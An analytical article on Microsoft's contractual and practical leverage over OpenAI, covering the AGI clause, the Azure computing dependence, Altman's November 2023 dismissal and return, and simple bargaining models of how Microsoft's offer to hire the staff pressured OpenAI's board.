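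OpenAI gave up most of this leverage in October 2025, in the same agreement in which Microsoft consented to OpenAI's restructuring. From then on, declaring AGI would not have ended Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. Verified AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

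The April agreement dealt with two of these. It ended exclusivity immediately, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Ámbito gives the percentage as 20%, which neither company has confirmed, and cites leaked documents showing net payments to Microsoft of $865.8 million in the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* puts that share at 20% too, citing The Information.

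Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge and The Decoder read the agreement the same way. They are probably right, although the companies did not name the clause and the phrase applies only to the payments. If the October terms on research still stand, AGI could in principle end Microsoft's access to confidential methods before 2030.

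Each company gave up something it could have used against the other. A declaration of AGI can no longer stop OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, but Microsoft can't prevent OpenAI from licensing its models to Amazon or Google. OpenAI gained new customers and a limit on what it owes, but lost the means to withdraw its most powerful models from Microsoft before 2033. If OpenAI's board thought Microsoft was using such a model irresponsibly, it would have to rely on the undefined "guardrails", assuming they are still in the contract. The bargain looks fairly even commercially, but it weakened the public purpose that the clause was meant to protect.

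### Computing supply

Weights and code are useful only to someone with the computers to run them. In 2023 Microsoft had both the licence and the computers, while OpenAI could use only Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

If Microsoft had withdrawn the machines, ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sold to developers would have gone offline, and OpenAI's researchers could not have trained new models. A withdrawal might have released OpenAI from its promise to use only Azure, but the company would have needed a lot of capacity quickly. Chips were scarce, and OpenAI had been turning users away even with Microsoft as a willing supplier. With no revenue from its products, it would have depended on its cash and on how long its staff were prepared to wait.

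The licence would have reduced Microsoft's losses if it had cut OpenAI off. Normally a supplier that cuts off an important customer loses the sales, and if it also resells the customer's product, it loses that too. Microsoft could have kept offering OpenAI's existing models to its own customers, because it had the weights and the computers to run them. A withdrawal would still have cost Microsoft money, but less than it would have cost an ordinary cloud company, so OpenAI had more reason to take the possibility seriously, even if nobody at Microsoft mentioned it.

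OpenAI's dependence on Azure has fallen since then, partly because it needed more computing than Microsoft could provide. It joined SoftBank and the American software and cloud company Oracle in Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project. The October 2025 agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal and let OpenAI run products other than its API on any cloud. It also let OpenAI sell API access to American national security customers, whichever cloud they used.

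The remaining exclusivity soon caused a dispute. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Marketing Edge reported, drawing on Reuters. AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. According to The Decoder, which cites The Information, Microsoft was concerned that OpenAI's plan to sell on AWS could break the Azure contract, and this was the immediate reason for the April negotiations. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes personally. OpenAI was in a much better position to ask for an end to exclusivity than in 2023, because another large cloud company was ready to pay for access.

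Microsoft still has some influence as a supplier. It remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure is two and a half times what it agreed to add at AWS in February. If Microsoft withdrew today, OpenAI would lose a large part of its capacity and probably have to limit its services while it looked for more. But it could keep operating on its other suppliers' machines, which it could not have done in 2023.

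Using several suppliers does not remove all the risk. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The cost is about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. The deal adds to Anthropic's commitment to Amazon and makes the lab less dependent on any one cloud, but SpaceXAI is also a direct competitor.

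Microsoft would also have more to lose from a withdrawal now. The Business Times' *OpenAI accounted for likely 70% of Microsoft’s AI sales, disclosures show* reports a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI provided about 70% of those sales in the financial year to June 2026. Bloomberg divided the $24.1 billion that Microsoft received from OpenAI by an estimated $34 billion of total AI sales. It based the $34 billion on the assumption that AI sales kept growing at the 123% a year Microsoft had reported in March, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills at the end of September, up from $6.0 billion in June, and would find them harder to pay if Microsoft stopped supplying it with computing power.

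## November 2023: what Microsoft did

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and Microsoft had no power to overrule it. By the next evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new company that could employ Altman and anyone who left with him. By the night of Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI had announced his return, and Microsoft's executives had discussed with him who should sit on the new board.

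The evidence from Musk's lawsuit is an incomplete record of Microsoft's role. Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits released in January 2026 to support his case, as GeekWire noted, and the defendants' lawyers added their own documents at the trial. Several messages refer to phone calls that have no transcript. Nadella gave the fullest account from Microsoft's side when he testified on May 11, 2026, but he was defending his company against Musk's claims.

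### The dismissal

OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. On Thursday, November 16, these four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Murati that evening, which gave her less than a day to prepare.

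At noon Pacific time on Friday, the board told Altman he was fired and immediately published its announcement. Murati had called Nadella and Kevin Scott minutes earlier. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". Nadella testified that he had known nothing beforehand and was "pretty surprised, to say the least", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He thought a director should have contacted him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. He had appeared on stage with Altman at an OpenAI event about two weeks before the firing.

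The announcement gave little explanation. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) quoted its main charge the same afternoon, that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that former directors gave more detail at the trial, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and describing concerns about safety procedures. Toner and McCauley testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about ChatGPT's release.

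Some of the directors' information came from OpenAI executives. Sutskever gave the board a 52-page memo, and Field reports that Murati gave him much of the material, including screenshots. Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially strengthened the board's own. Murati said in her deposition that her complaints were entirely about management.

Microsoft knew very little of this when it planned its response. Nadella first wanted to know whether the board had found fraud, financial misconduct, a security risk or an ethical violation, according to The American Bazaar (2026). He spoke to directors but said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. In court he said the wording "just didn't sort of suffice" for the chief executive of a company that Microsoft had invested in and worked with so closely, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI board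 drama, ‘amateur city’*.

On Sunday morning, Scott tried to explain the dismissal in an email to Microsoft's communications chief, Frank Shaw, copying Nadella and other executives. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) published the opening lines. Scott wrote that Microsoft's "best understanding" was that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over a variety of issues. Scott was an outsider reconstructing events two days later, and his account made the dismissal sound more like a personal conflict than the directors' later testimony did.

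OpenAI began to lose people on the first day. The board removed Brockman as a director when it dismissed Altman, and Brockman resigned from the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers had also resigned by Friday night. According to Scott, a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would follow.

Microsoft had reason to worry about its dependence on OpenAI. In 2022, Nadella had written in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft supplied the operating system for IBM's personal computer in 1981 and later became the more powerful company. According to GeekWire, Nadella told the court that Microsoft had been outsourcing much of its core AI development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

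### Microsoft RAI Inc.

At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free to talk. Altman replied that he was on a call with the board. "Good", Nadella wrote, and asked Altman to call afterwards because he had "one idea". Neither man described the idea in the messages, but it may have been the plan that Nadella sent Altman that evening.

At 8:25 p.m., Nadella forwarded Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and most senior lawyer, and Altman answered "kk". Smith wrote that Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"). Once it existed, Microsoft could put money into it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Smith said Microsoft was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head".

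Press accounts differ slightly on how far the plan had got. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft had already established the subsidiary by the morning after the dismissal. Smith's message is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time. It shows that the lawyers had finished their work by Saturday evening, about 32 hours after Altman's dismissal, but Microsoft still had to file the papers, which it planned to do when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. The American Bazaar reports that the legal work itself took less than 24 hours.

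Microsoft estimated that hiring the OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion. The money would have matched the employees' pay and replaced the OpenAI equity they would lose by leaving before it vested. Nadella confirmed the figure in his deposition. Gulf News attributes the estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders, but GeekWire's attribution to Microsoft is more convincing because it rests on the deposition.

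Microsoft would have spent almost twice as much on OpenAI's staff as the $13 billion it had promised to invest in the company since 2019. If all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had moved, it would have paid an average of about $32 million each. The average could be misleading, because senior researchers had much larger stakes than recent recruits. It is unclear how many people Microsoft assumed would come, or whether it made the estimate before or after Nadella's public offer.

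Smith wrote "if", which suggests that the subsidiary was a contingency plan. But Nadella sent the plan to Altman while Altman was negotiating his return with the board. So by Saturday night Altman knew that he could take his colleagues to Microsoft if the talks failed. The published messages do not show whether anyone told the directors about the subsidiary that night.

### The weekend negotiations

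Altman and the board continued to talk on Sunday, November 19. He and Murati exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, starting early that evening. Although Murati's complaints had contributed to his dismissal, she was now trying to help him return. As interim chief executive, she had apparently even rehired him, since Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew about it and she said he did.

According to one of Altman's messages, D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept a "configuration", apparently a proposal for a new board. Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it "doesn't work" and that they needed to prepare for "plan b", probably the move to Microsoft. If Altman described the conversation accurately, Nadella had joined him in rejecting terms proposed by a sitting director. This is hard to reconcile with Nadella's testimony, reported in Republic World's *'Amateur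 City'*, that Microsoft did not pressure the board to reinstate Altman. But the message is Altman's summary of what Nadella had said, and it describes no threat.

The directors then decided to appoint another interim chief executive. Altman asked Murati whether things looked good or bad, adding that "satya and others" were anxious. She answered, "Directionally very bad." The directors had explained their reasons to her again and did not want Altman to join the meeting. When he asked who would replace her, she said a "rando twitch guy", meaning Emmett Shear, the co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. She told Altman she hoped "Satya can help undo this".

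Murati also wrote to Nadella several times between Friday and Monday, in what Field describes as a largely one-sided exchange. In one message she told him she was not putting her name on something, apparently the board's statement that Sunday. In it, the board said it "firmly stands by its decision" because Altman's conduct had made it impossible to supervise the company properly.

Toner gave a less sympathetic account of Murati. She testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and did not want to tell her team that she had influenced the directors in her conversations with them. According to Toner, Murati would serve as interim chief only if the board made its decision look legitimate, but did not see that her own support could do much to make it legitimate.

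### The public offer and the employees' letter

On Sunday night, with Altman still out, Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire him and key members of his team. Neither Altman nor Brockman settled into a job there, but some journalists treated the move as complete. On Monday morning, Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that the two "now work for Microsoft". Both returned to OpenAI within two days.

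Nadella testified that he had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employees who might leave. Toner and Field both describe this as an offer to the entire staff.

By Monday, OpenAI's employees were signing a letter to the board. They threatened to quit and join the new Microsoft subsidiary unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They wrote that the way the board had removed the two men had "undermined our mission and company". They also objected that the directors had replaced Murati, who was the first to sign, as interim chief within two days of appointing her.

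More than 750 people signed within days, according to Field. Press reports at the time put OpenAI's staff at about 770, so almost everyone had signed. These employees were willing to threaten to leave, but the count doesn't show how many would have moved. Murati had told Altman before the letter went to the board that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want him in charge of AGI.

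Sutskever also signed the petition, although he had voted to remove Altman. He was still a director, so he was calling for his own resignation. Early on Monday, Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" and she replied, "It seems so. Ilya signed our petition."

Sutskever expressed regret on X, as Meyer (2023) reported on November 21. In court in 2026, he said he had voted for the dismissal because Altman was "not completely candid" with executives and directors, but had later feared the decision could destroy the company, according to Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), which relied on reporting by The New York Times. His change of side did not by itself give Altman a majority, because three of the four remaining directors still had to decide what to do. The board did not resign that day.

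Murati, OpenAI's technology chief, wrote to Nadella again later on Monday morning. She asked him to make a public statement soon in support of the whole OpenAI team, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon". She meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and Musk, who had started a competing company called xAI. She was asking the head of OpenAI's largest investor to help keep her staff together after he had just offered to employ them.

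### The text thread about the new board

By Tuesday, November 21, Altman and the directors were discussing a new board. That morning Altman texted Nadella and Scott that he had a "positive update, ish", and later that things looked "reasonably positive" for a board of five. Shear was talking to the remaining directors. Nadella asked whether it was "still the plan" to appoint Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, which suggests they had already discussed the board elsewhere.

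When the lawyers released the thread in January, they hid the names of candidates who had not been chosen at the time. The court received a version with the names visible when Nadella testified, and GeekWire reported on it. The table lists the people about whom the messages contain the most information.

| Candidate | Background | Response from Microsoft's executives | Joined the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
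| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Scott: "strong, strong no"; Nadella also objected | No |
| Bing Gordon | Former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | No |
| Belinda Johnson | Former operations chief of Airbnb | Scott called her "great"; Nadella liked the message | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Yes, in March 2024 |
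| Ursula Burns | Former head of Xerox | Nadella suggested her | No |
| Anne Sweeney | Netflix director, former Disney television executive | Smith suggested her | No |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Smith suggested her; Scott agreed | No |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury Secretary | Smith considered him "too risky" | Yes, until November 2025 |

Scott also suggested Amy Rao of Human Rights Watch, Emilie Choi of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Julia Hartz, a founder of the ticketing company Eventbrite. He also proposed Ciporra Herman, a former Facebook finance executive, Maynard Webb, who had run the call-centre company LiveOps, and Jeff Weiner, the former head of LinkedIn. He offered to quit Microsoft for six months and serve too, although he said he was "not really serious". Nadella gave that offer a thumbs down.

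Nadella told the court he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Greene had run Google's cloud business, and Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board and still had connections to the company. A director sees confidential plans and can influence the choice of suppliers, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to keep people close to its competitors off OpenAI's board.

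These were objections to particular people, and at least one was in reply to a question from Altman. He texted Nadella, "would [redacted] be ok with you?" and Nadella answered, "No." The first release concealed the name, but the candidate was probably Greene, because Scott, not Altman, had brought up Gordon, the other person Nadella admitted objecting to.

By evening, Altman had proposed a three-person board of Summers, D'Angelo and the technology executive Bret Taylor. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal.

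Smith was worried about Summers, whom he considered clever "but so mercurial", and told Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry". He may have thought that Taylor would support Altman and that D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, would not, leaving Summers with the deciding vote. Altman said he would accept the arrangement given his conversations with Summers and the state of the talks. He called it "bullshit" but said he wanted to save the company, and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?"

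Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman sent him the number. Altman later thanked the group for its "partnership and trust" and said he was looking forward to a long-term arrangement "you can really depend on".

### The board that took over

OpenAI announced Altman's return late on November 21, California time. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined him to form the new board. Nadella wrote on X that the changes were a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Microsoft never had to use the subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff, because most of them stayed at OpenAI.

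The new board was partly what Microsoft's executives wanted. Neither person Nadella had objected to joined it, but Summers did, despite Smith's concern. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates, none of whom was among the first appointments. Desmond-Hellmann was the only one of them appointed later, four months after Nadella had suggested her.

The effect of the objections is hard to judge. The other directors might never have accepted Greene or Gordon, and the published thread shows only the discussion on Altman's side. GeekWire described Microsoft's role as "closer to a shadow veto". Microsoft's influence over Altman's proposals is easier to establish than its influence over the directors who had to approve them, because Altman asked the executives for their views and treated their answers as important.

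After Nadella testified, Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that a for-profit corporation was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit" and that Microsoft had vetted the people who now sit on OpenAI's boards. The messages support the vetting claim for only some of them. By May 2026 the nonprofit's board had eight members. Taylor and D'Angelo had been in Altman's proposal, Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann, and Altman had rejoined in 2024. GeekWire's account of the thread does not name the other four as candidates: the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman.

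Musk's lawyers also asked Nadella why none of the directors he had suggested came from AI safety, when some of the departing directors had worked on safety and governance. Nadella replied that he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He thought the board needed enough maturity to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". His answer shows that by good governance he meant having directors who could keep the company running. The old board, by contrast, had dismissed Altman partly because it did not trust what he told it about safety.

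### How Nadella explained Microsoft's actions

Nadella presented the job offers as a way to limit the damage from a crisis others had caused. He said in his deposition that hiring OpenAI's people was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. In court he named the possibilities that worried him, including a new company started by Altman and Brockman, or a move to Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band", he said. He was also trying to reassure Microsoft's customers that the services they bought would continue.

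He also said he had wanted to help the directors "get control of their own employees", because a mass departure would hurt both companies. The public offer alone could hardly have done that, since it gave employees somewhere to go. His two aims were compatible only if the offer was meant for people who were leaving anyway. By Saturday, Microsoft had some evidence that many would leave, including Friday's resignations and employees' promises to follow Altman. The letter that mentioned the subsidiary came later.

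Nadella openly criticised the directors, calling their handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and suggesting that jealousy or poor communication might have been behind it. He had not received a detailed explanation from them.

Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had begun the discussion about choosing the new board, and that the directors could have ignored his views. The messages are consistent with both claims. Altman sent the first of the published texts that Tuesday and asked the Microsoft executives for their opinion. Asked in court what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had ignored its recommendations, Nadella answered, "None." That accurately describes Microsoft's contractual rights. But the executives did more than answer Altman's questions. They proposed about a dozen names of their own, and Nadella asked to speak to a prospective director before the appointment.

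Nadella told the technology journalist Kara Swisher in a podcast interview that Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI was "not hands off". He also said of OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". Musk's lawyers later questioned him about that remark and offered it as evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

Nadella said that he had been talking about technology. He had wanted to reassure customers during the crisis that Microsoft's AI services would survive if OpenAI "imploded", and that "it all just doesn't disappear". He also said in 2023 that Microsoft had "the people", "the compute" and "the data", a remark that Musk's lawyers cited. Both remarks fit his explanation reasonably well. Microsoft ran the computers beneath OpenAI's models, sold its own products built on top of those models and held a licence that could outlast the lab. Nadella was claiming that Microsoft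 could manage without OpenAI, not that it could tell OpenAI's board what to do.

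## Why an offer to hire the staff can move a board

Microsoft could not order OpenAI's board to reinstate Altman, but the board agreed to do so within two days of Nadella's public offer to hire him and his colleagues. Such an offer can put pressure on a board in two ways. It makes quitting safer for employees, which makes their threat to quit more credible. It also changes what the lab and the investor would each have left if the staff quit, and therefore the terms each side will accept.

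Two small models show how this works. All the numbers in them are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

### How an offer changes the employees' decision

An employee thinking of quitting has to guess what everyone else will do. A lab's shares are valuable and its work is interesting while the team stays together, but if most of the team leaves, those who remain own shares in a failing company.

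Suppose staying is worth 10 to an employee if most colleagues stay and 1 if most of them go. Leaving is worth 4 to someone who has to find a new job alone and gives up unvested equity, which is promised shares that an employee loses by leaving too early. If another company promises to match the employee's pay and equity, leaving is worth 8. For simplicity, the value of leaving doesn't depend on how many others go.

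| Employee's choice | Most colleagues stay | Most colleagues leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 1 |
| Leave without a matching offer | 4 | 4 |
| Leave with a matching offer | 8 | 8 |

Let p be the employee's estimate of the chance that most colleagues will leave. Staying is worth 10 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 10 − 9p on average. Without a matching offer, leaving is worth 4, so it is better only if p is above 6/9, or about 67%. With the offer, leaving is worth 8, so it is better if p is above 2/9, or about 22%.

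An employee who puts the chance of a mass exit at 30% values staying at 7.3. This person would stay without the offer and leave with it, even if their opinion of Altman and the board had not changed.

The offer alone doesn't cause a mass exit, because if everyone is sure that everyone else will stay, staying is worth 10 and leaving only 8. Employees first need a reason to think their colleagues might leave. An open letter can provide one, because employees can see how many people have signed it. Each new signature makes a mass exit look more likely, which gives the next person more reason to sign. With a matching offer available, a fairly small group can start this process.

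Altman wanted the letter to say where employees would go if they quit. Shortly before midnight on Sunday, November 19, he told Murati that OpenAI's leaders needed "a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join", according to the trial exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*. The letter that employees signed on Monday made this threat.

### How the offer changes the bargain

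In the second model, a lab and its investor can create 100 units of value by continuing to work together. Each must receive at least its outside option, and they divide the rest equally. Economists often use this rule, which follows from work by the mathematician John Nash in 1950. Real negotiators may divide the gains differently, for example if one side is in more of a hurry.

The lab's share is its own outside option plus half of whatever remains after subtracting both options from 100.

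| Situation if talks fail | Lab's option | Investor's option | Lab gets | Investor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stay at the lab | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Staff scatter to other companies | 5 | 10 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Staff join the investor | 5 | 50 | 27.5 | 72.5 |

If the two sides failed to agree, a lab with loyal staff could find another partner, an option worth 40. The investor would have only an ageing copy of the technology, worth 10. In a deal, each side gets the value of its option plus half of the remaining 50, so the lab gets 40 + 25 = 65.

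If the staff would join the investor instead, the lab's outside option falls to 5 and the investor's rises to 50, because the investor holds a licence and would employ people who know how to use it. That leaves 45 to split equally, so the lab gets 5 + 22.5 = 27.5.

The middle row shows the two effects separately. The lab loses 17.5 because its own alternative got worse, and a further 20 because the investor's got better. A mass exit therefore weakens the lab's bargaining position more if the staff go to the investor than if they go to several unconnected companies. The investor gains this advantage before it hires anyone, as long as the lab believes the staff would come.

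Nadella publicly presented Microsoft as safe in either case. "Irrespective of where Sam is, he's working with Microsoft", he told Bloomberg Television on Monday, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. He had commercial reasons to say so, since Microsoft's customers and shareholders were worried. But a negotiator who can accept a breakdown of talks also has more leverage.

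### A board that is willing to let the company fail

The bargaining model assumes that the lab's board wants as much of the 100 as it can get. But OpenAI's directors had a duty under their charter to put humanity before investors, and at least one director was prepared to accept the company's collapse.

Sutskever described the argument under oath in October 2025, in testimony published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, or, as Sutskever put it, "something to the effect of that", though he remembered her words as even more direct. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would have agreed with her, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

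Murati had a similar impression and told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit. The usual threat, that a decision will ruin the company, has little effect on directors who think ruin may be the better result.

Microsoft's offer changed what would happen if the staff left. Suppose that, without such an offer, a board values keeping both the company and its decision to remove the chief executive at 10, and taking him back at 5. It values a collapse in which the staff scatter and the project ends at 6, because it thinks this is safer than leaving the technology in his hands. The board will then hold out even if it is certain that everyone will leave, because the worst result of holding out is worth 6 and giving in is worth only 5.

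Now suppose the staff would continue the same work at an investor that already has the technology, outside the board's supervision. The board values that result at 2. If q is the chance that the staff will really go, holding out is worth 10 − 8q, which is less than 5 when q is above 62.5%. A believable enough threat of resignation can therefore change the board's decision once the investor has made its offer, whereas no such threat could have done so before.

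Altman pointed out the same combination to Murati on Sunday night, writing that if the attempt to win back the company failed, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip". He meant Microsoft's subsidiary, Microsoft's computers and apparently its licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's nonprofit would have had no authority over the subsidiary.

According to Luciano-Adams, Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors when they considered how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. In her account, much as in the example, the offer mattered because it made holding out a worse way to serve that mission.

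A director could still have preferred to let the staff leave for Microsoft. Moving hundreds of people would have taken time, and some would have chosen other employers, so the work might have slowed. Microsoft might also have been more cautious than Altman, given the damage an accident could do to its other businesses. But the directors would have given up their own power to enforce caution in exchange for a delay of unknown length.

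OpenAI's directors did look for another way to keep the company under leaders they trusted. Over the first weekend they discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have taken over. Sutskever testified that he did not know which side approached the other first. He recalled a call in which Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic expressed excitement but raised practical difficulties. The talks ended very soon after they began.

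Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He remembered Toner as the most supportive director and said none of the others opposed it. According to Lopatto, Toner was more restrained in court, calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

In the bargaining model, a merger with Anthropic could have given the board a much better outside option. Microsoft could have blocked it through its right to approve mergers, but Sutskever did not know what Anthropic's practical difficulties were, so that right may have played no part in the failure of the talks. After the talks failed, the board had fewer ways to save the company without Altman.

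### Whether the threat was credible

The board had to judge whether Microsoft would keep its promise to hire the staff and whether the staff would keep their promise to go. There were reasons to doubt both.

Cost was an obvious drawback of hiring OpenAI's staff. Microsoft estimated that it would take about $25 billion. Atkins (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion, so $25 billion may have been an estimate and $29 billion a limit. Investors were about to value all of OpenAI at $86 billion. Microsoft would have paid between 29% and 34% of that for the staff alone, without getting the company's brand or customer contracts.

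Microsoft had a strong reason to pay. Nadella testified that he didn't want OpenAI's employees to "get picked off by these recruiters", according to Luciano-Adams. Microsoft's AI products depended on OpenAI's models, and a competitor that hired the team might have produced better ones.

California law made it easy for employees to leave OpenAI, which is based in the state. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids most non-compete agreements, the contracts that stop people from working for a competitor after they leave a job. The exceptions are mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In 2008, in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*, the California Supreme Court refused to add another exception for agreements that restrict an employee only narrowly.

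OpenAI could not have relied on an ordinary non-compete clause to stop its researchers from joining Microsoft or any other company. It could still have sued anyone who took confidential code or research, because California protects trade secrets. That protection would have been a greater obstacle for Google or Salesforce than for Microsoft, which already had a licence to use much of OpenAI's technology.

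Employees also had a lot of money at stake. They were in the middle of a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares directly from existing holders. For the staff of a private company, this may be the only chance for years to turn shares into cash. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy at the $86 billion valuation, and the sale was due to end in early December. They had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

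Employees had a strong reason to demand Altman's return, since it offered the best chance of saving the sale. But they also had a reason not to carry out their threat to go to Microsoft, because the sale would be lost if they all left. Once they believed the sale was lost anyway, they had less reason to stay.

Later reports suggest that many OpenAI employees would have moved to Microsoft unwillingly, if at all. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises Business Insider's interviews with current and former employees. One said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered the slowest of the large technology companies. Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match employees' compensation, and one employee doubted that it would replace their lost equity.

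These doubts would have made employees slower to leave. In the first model, someone who sees a 50% chance that the investor will match their equity would value leaving at 6, halfway between 4 and 8. This person would leave only if a mass exit seemed at least 44% likely, compared with 22% for someone who fully trusts the offer.

Replacing the equity would have cost the most. Sohail puts a typical OpenAI equity package at $2 million over four years. For about 770 employees, that comes to roughly $1.5 billion, a small part of Microsoft's estimate. The difference probably reflects the much larger holdings of senior staff and the rise in OpenAI's value since the grants. Microsoft would also have faced trouble among its own employees. Hundreds were reportedly furious that it had promised to match OpenAI's pay after laying off more than 10,000 people and freezing salaries that year.

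The Business Insider interviews are limited evidence because only a few employees spoke, all of them anonymously. Those who spoke after Altman's return also had a reason to play down any wish to leave, since they still worked at OpenAI or had friends there. Still, the interviews show that signing the letter did not mean an employee had decided to join Microsoft.

### Why an untested bluff can still work

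DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee from the same interviews, who said of the threat to leave, "It was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked." The directors didn't know this at the time. More than 750 people had signed the open letter, several researchers had already resigned, and Microsoft's chief executive had publicly said there were jobs for them.

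The board could find out whether the threat was real only by refusing to give in. It would keep both the company and its decision if the staff were bluffing, but it might permanently lose most of the team if they were serious. In the example with q, the board gives in whenever it thinks the chance of a mass exit is above 62.5%, whatever the employees privately intend.

The employees may not have known what they would do either. Someone who didn't want to join Microsoft might still have gone if everyone on their team did, because staying would have meant an empty office and worthless shares. So hundreds of people who were bluffing could have ended up leaving. Interviews about what each person wanted can't rule this out.

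Signing was also easier than leaving. If the letter worked, Altman would return and nobody would have to move. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. More people therefore probably signed than were ready to leave, but the directors had no good way to tell how many would go.

Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. The threats would have been easier to doubt if Microsoft had not offered the employees jobs.

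### Other reasons for the reversal

Microsoft's offer reached employees who were already angry, and several other pressures pointed the same way.

Loyalty to Altman was one of them. People began to resign on the first day, before Microsoft had announced any plans. Field reports that hundreds of employees campaigned online for his return, and that many posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But that sentence is more about colleagues than about Altman, and one employee in the Business Insider interviews said Altman was not the best chief executive.

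The same employee added that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Financial interest and loyalty are hard to separate here. Altman's return best protected the share sale, so employees would have signed the letter whether they admired him or only wanted to sell their shares.

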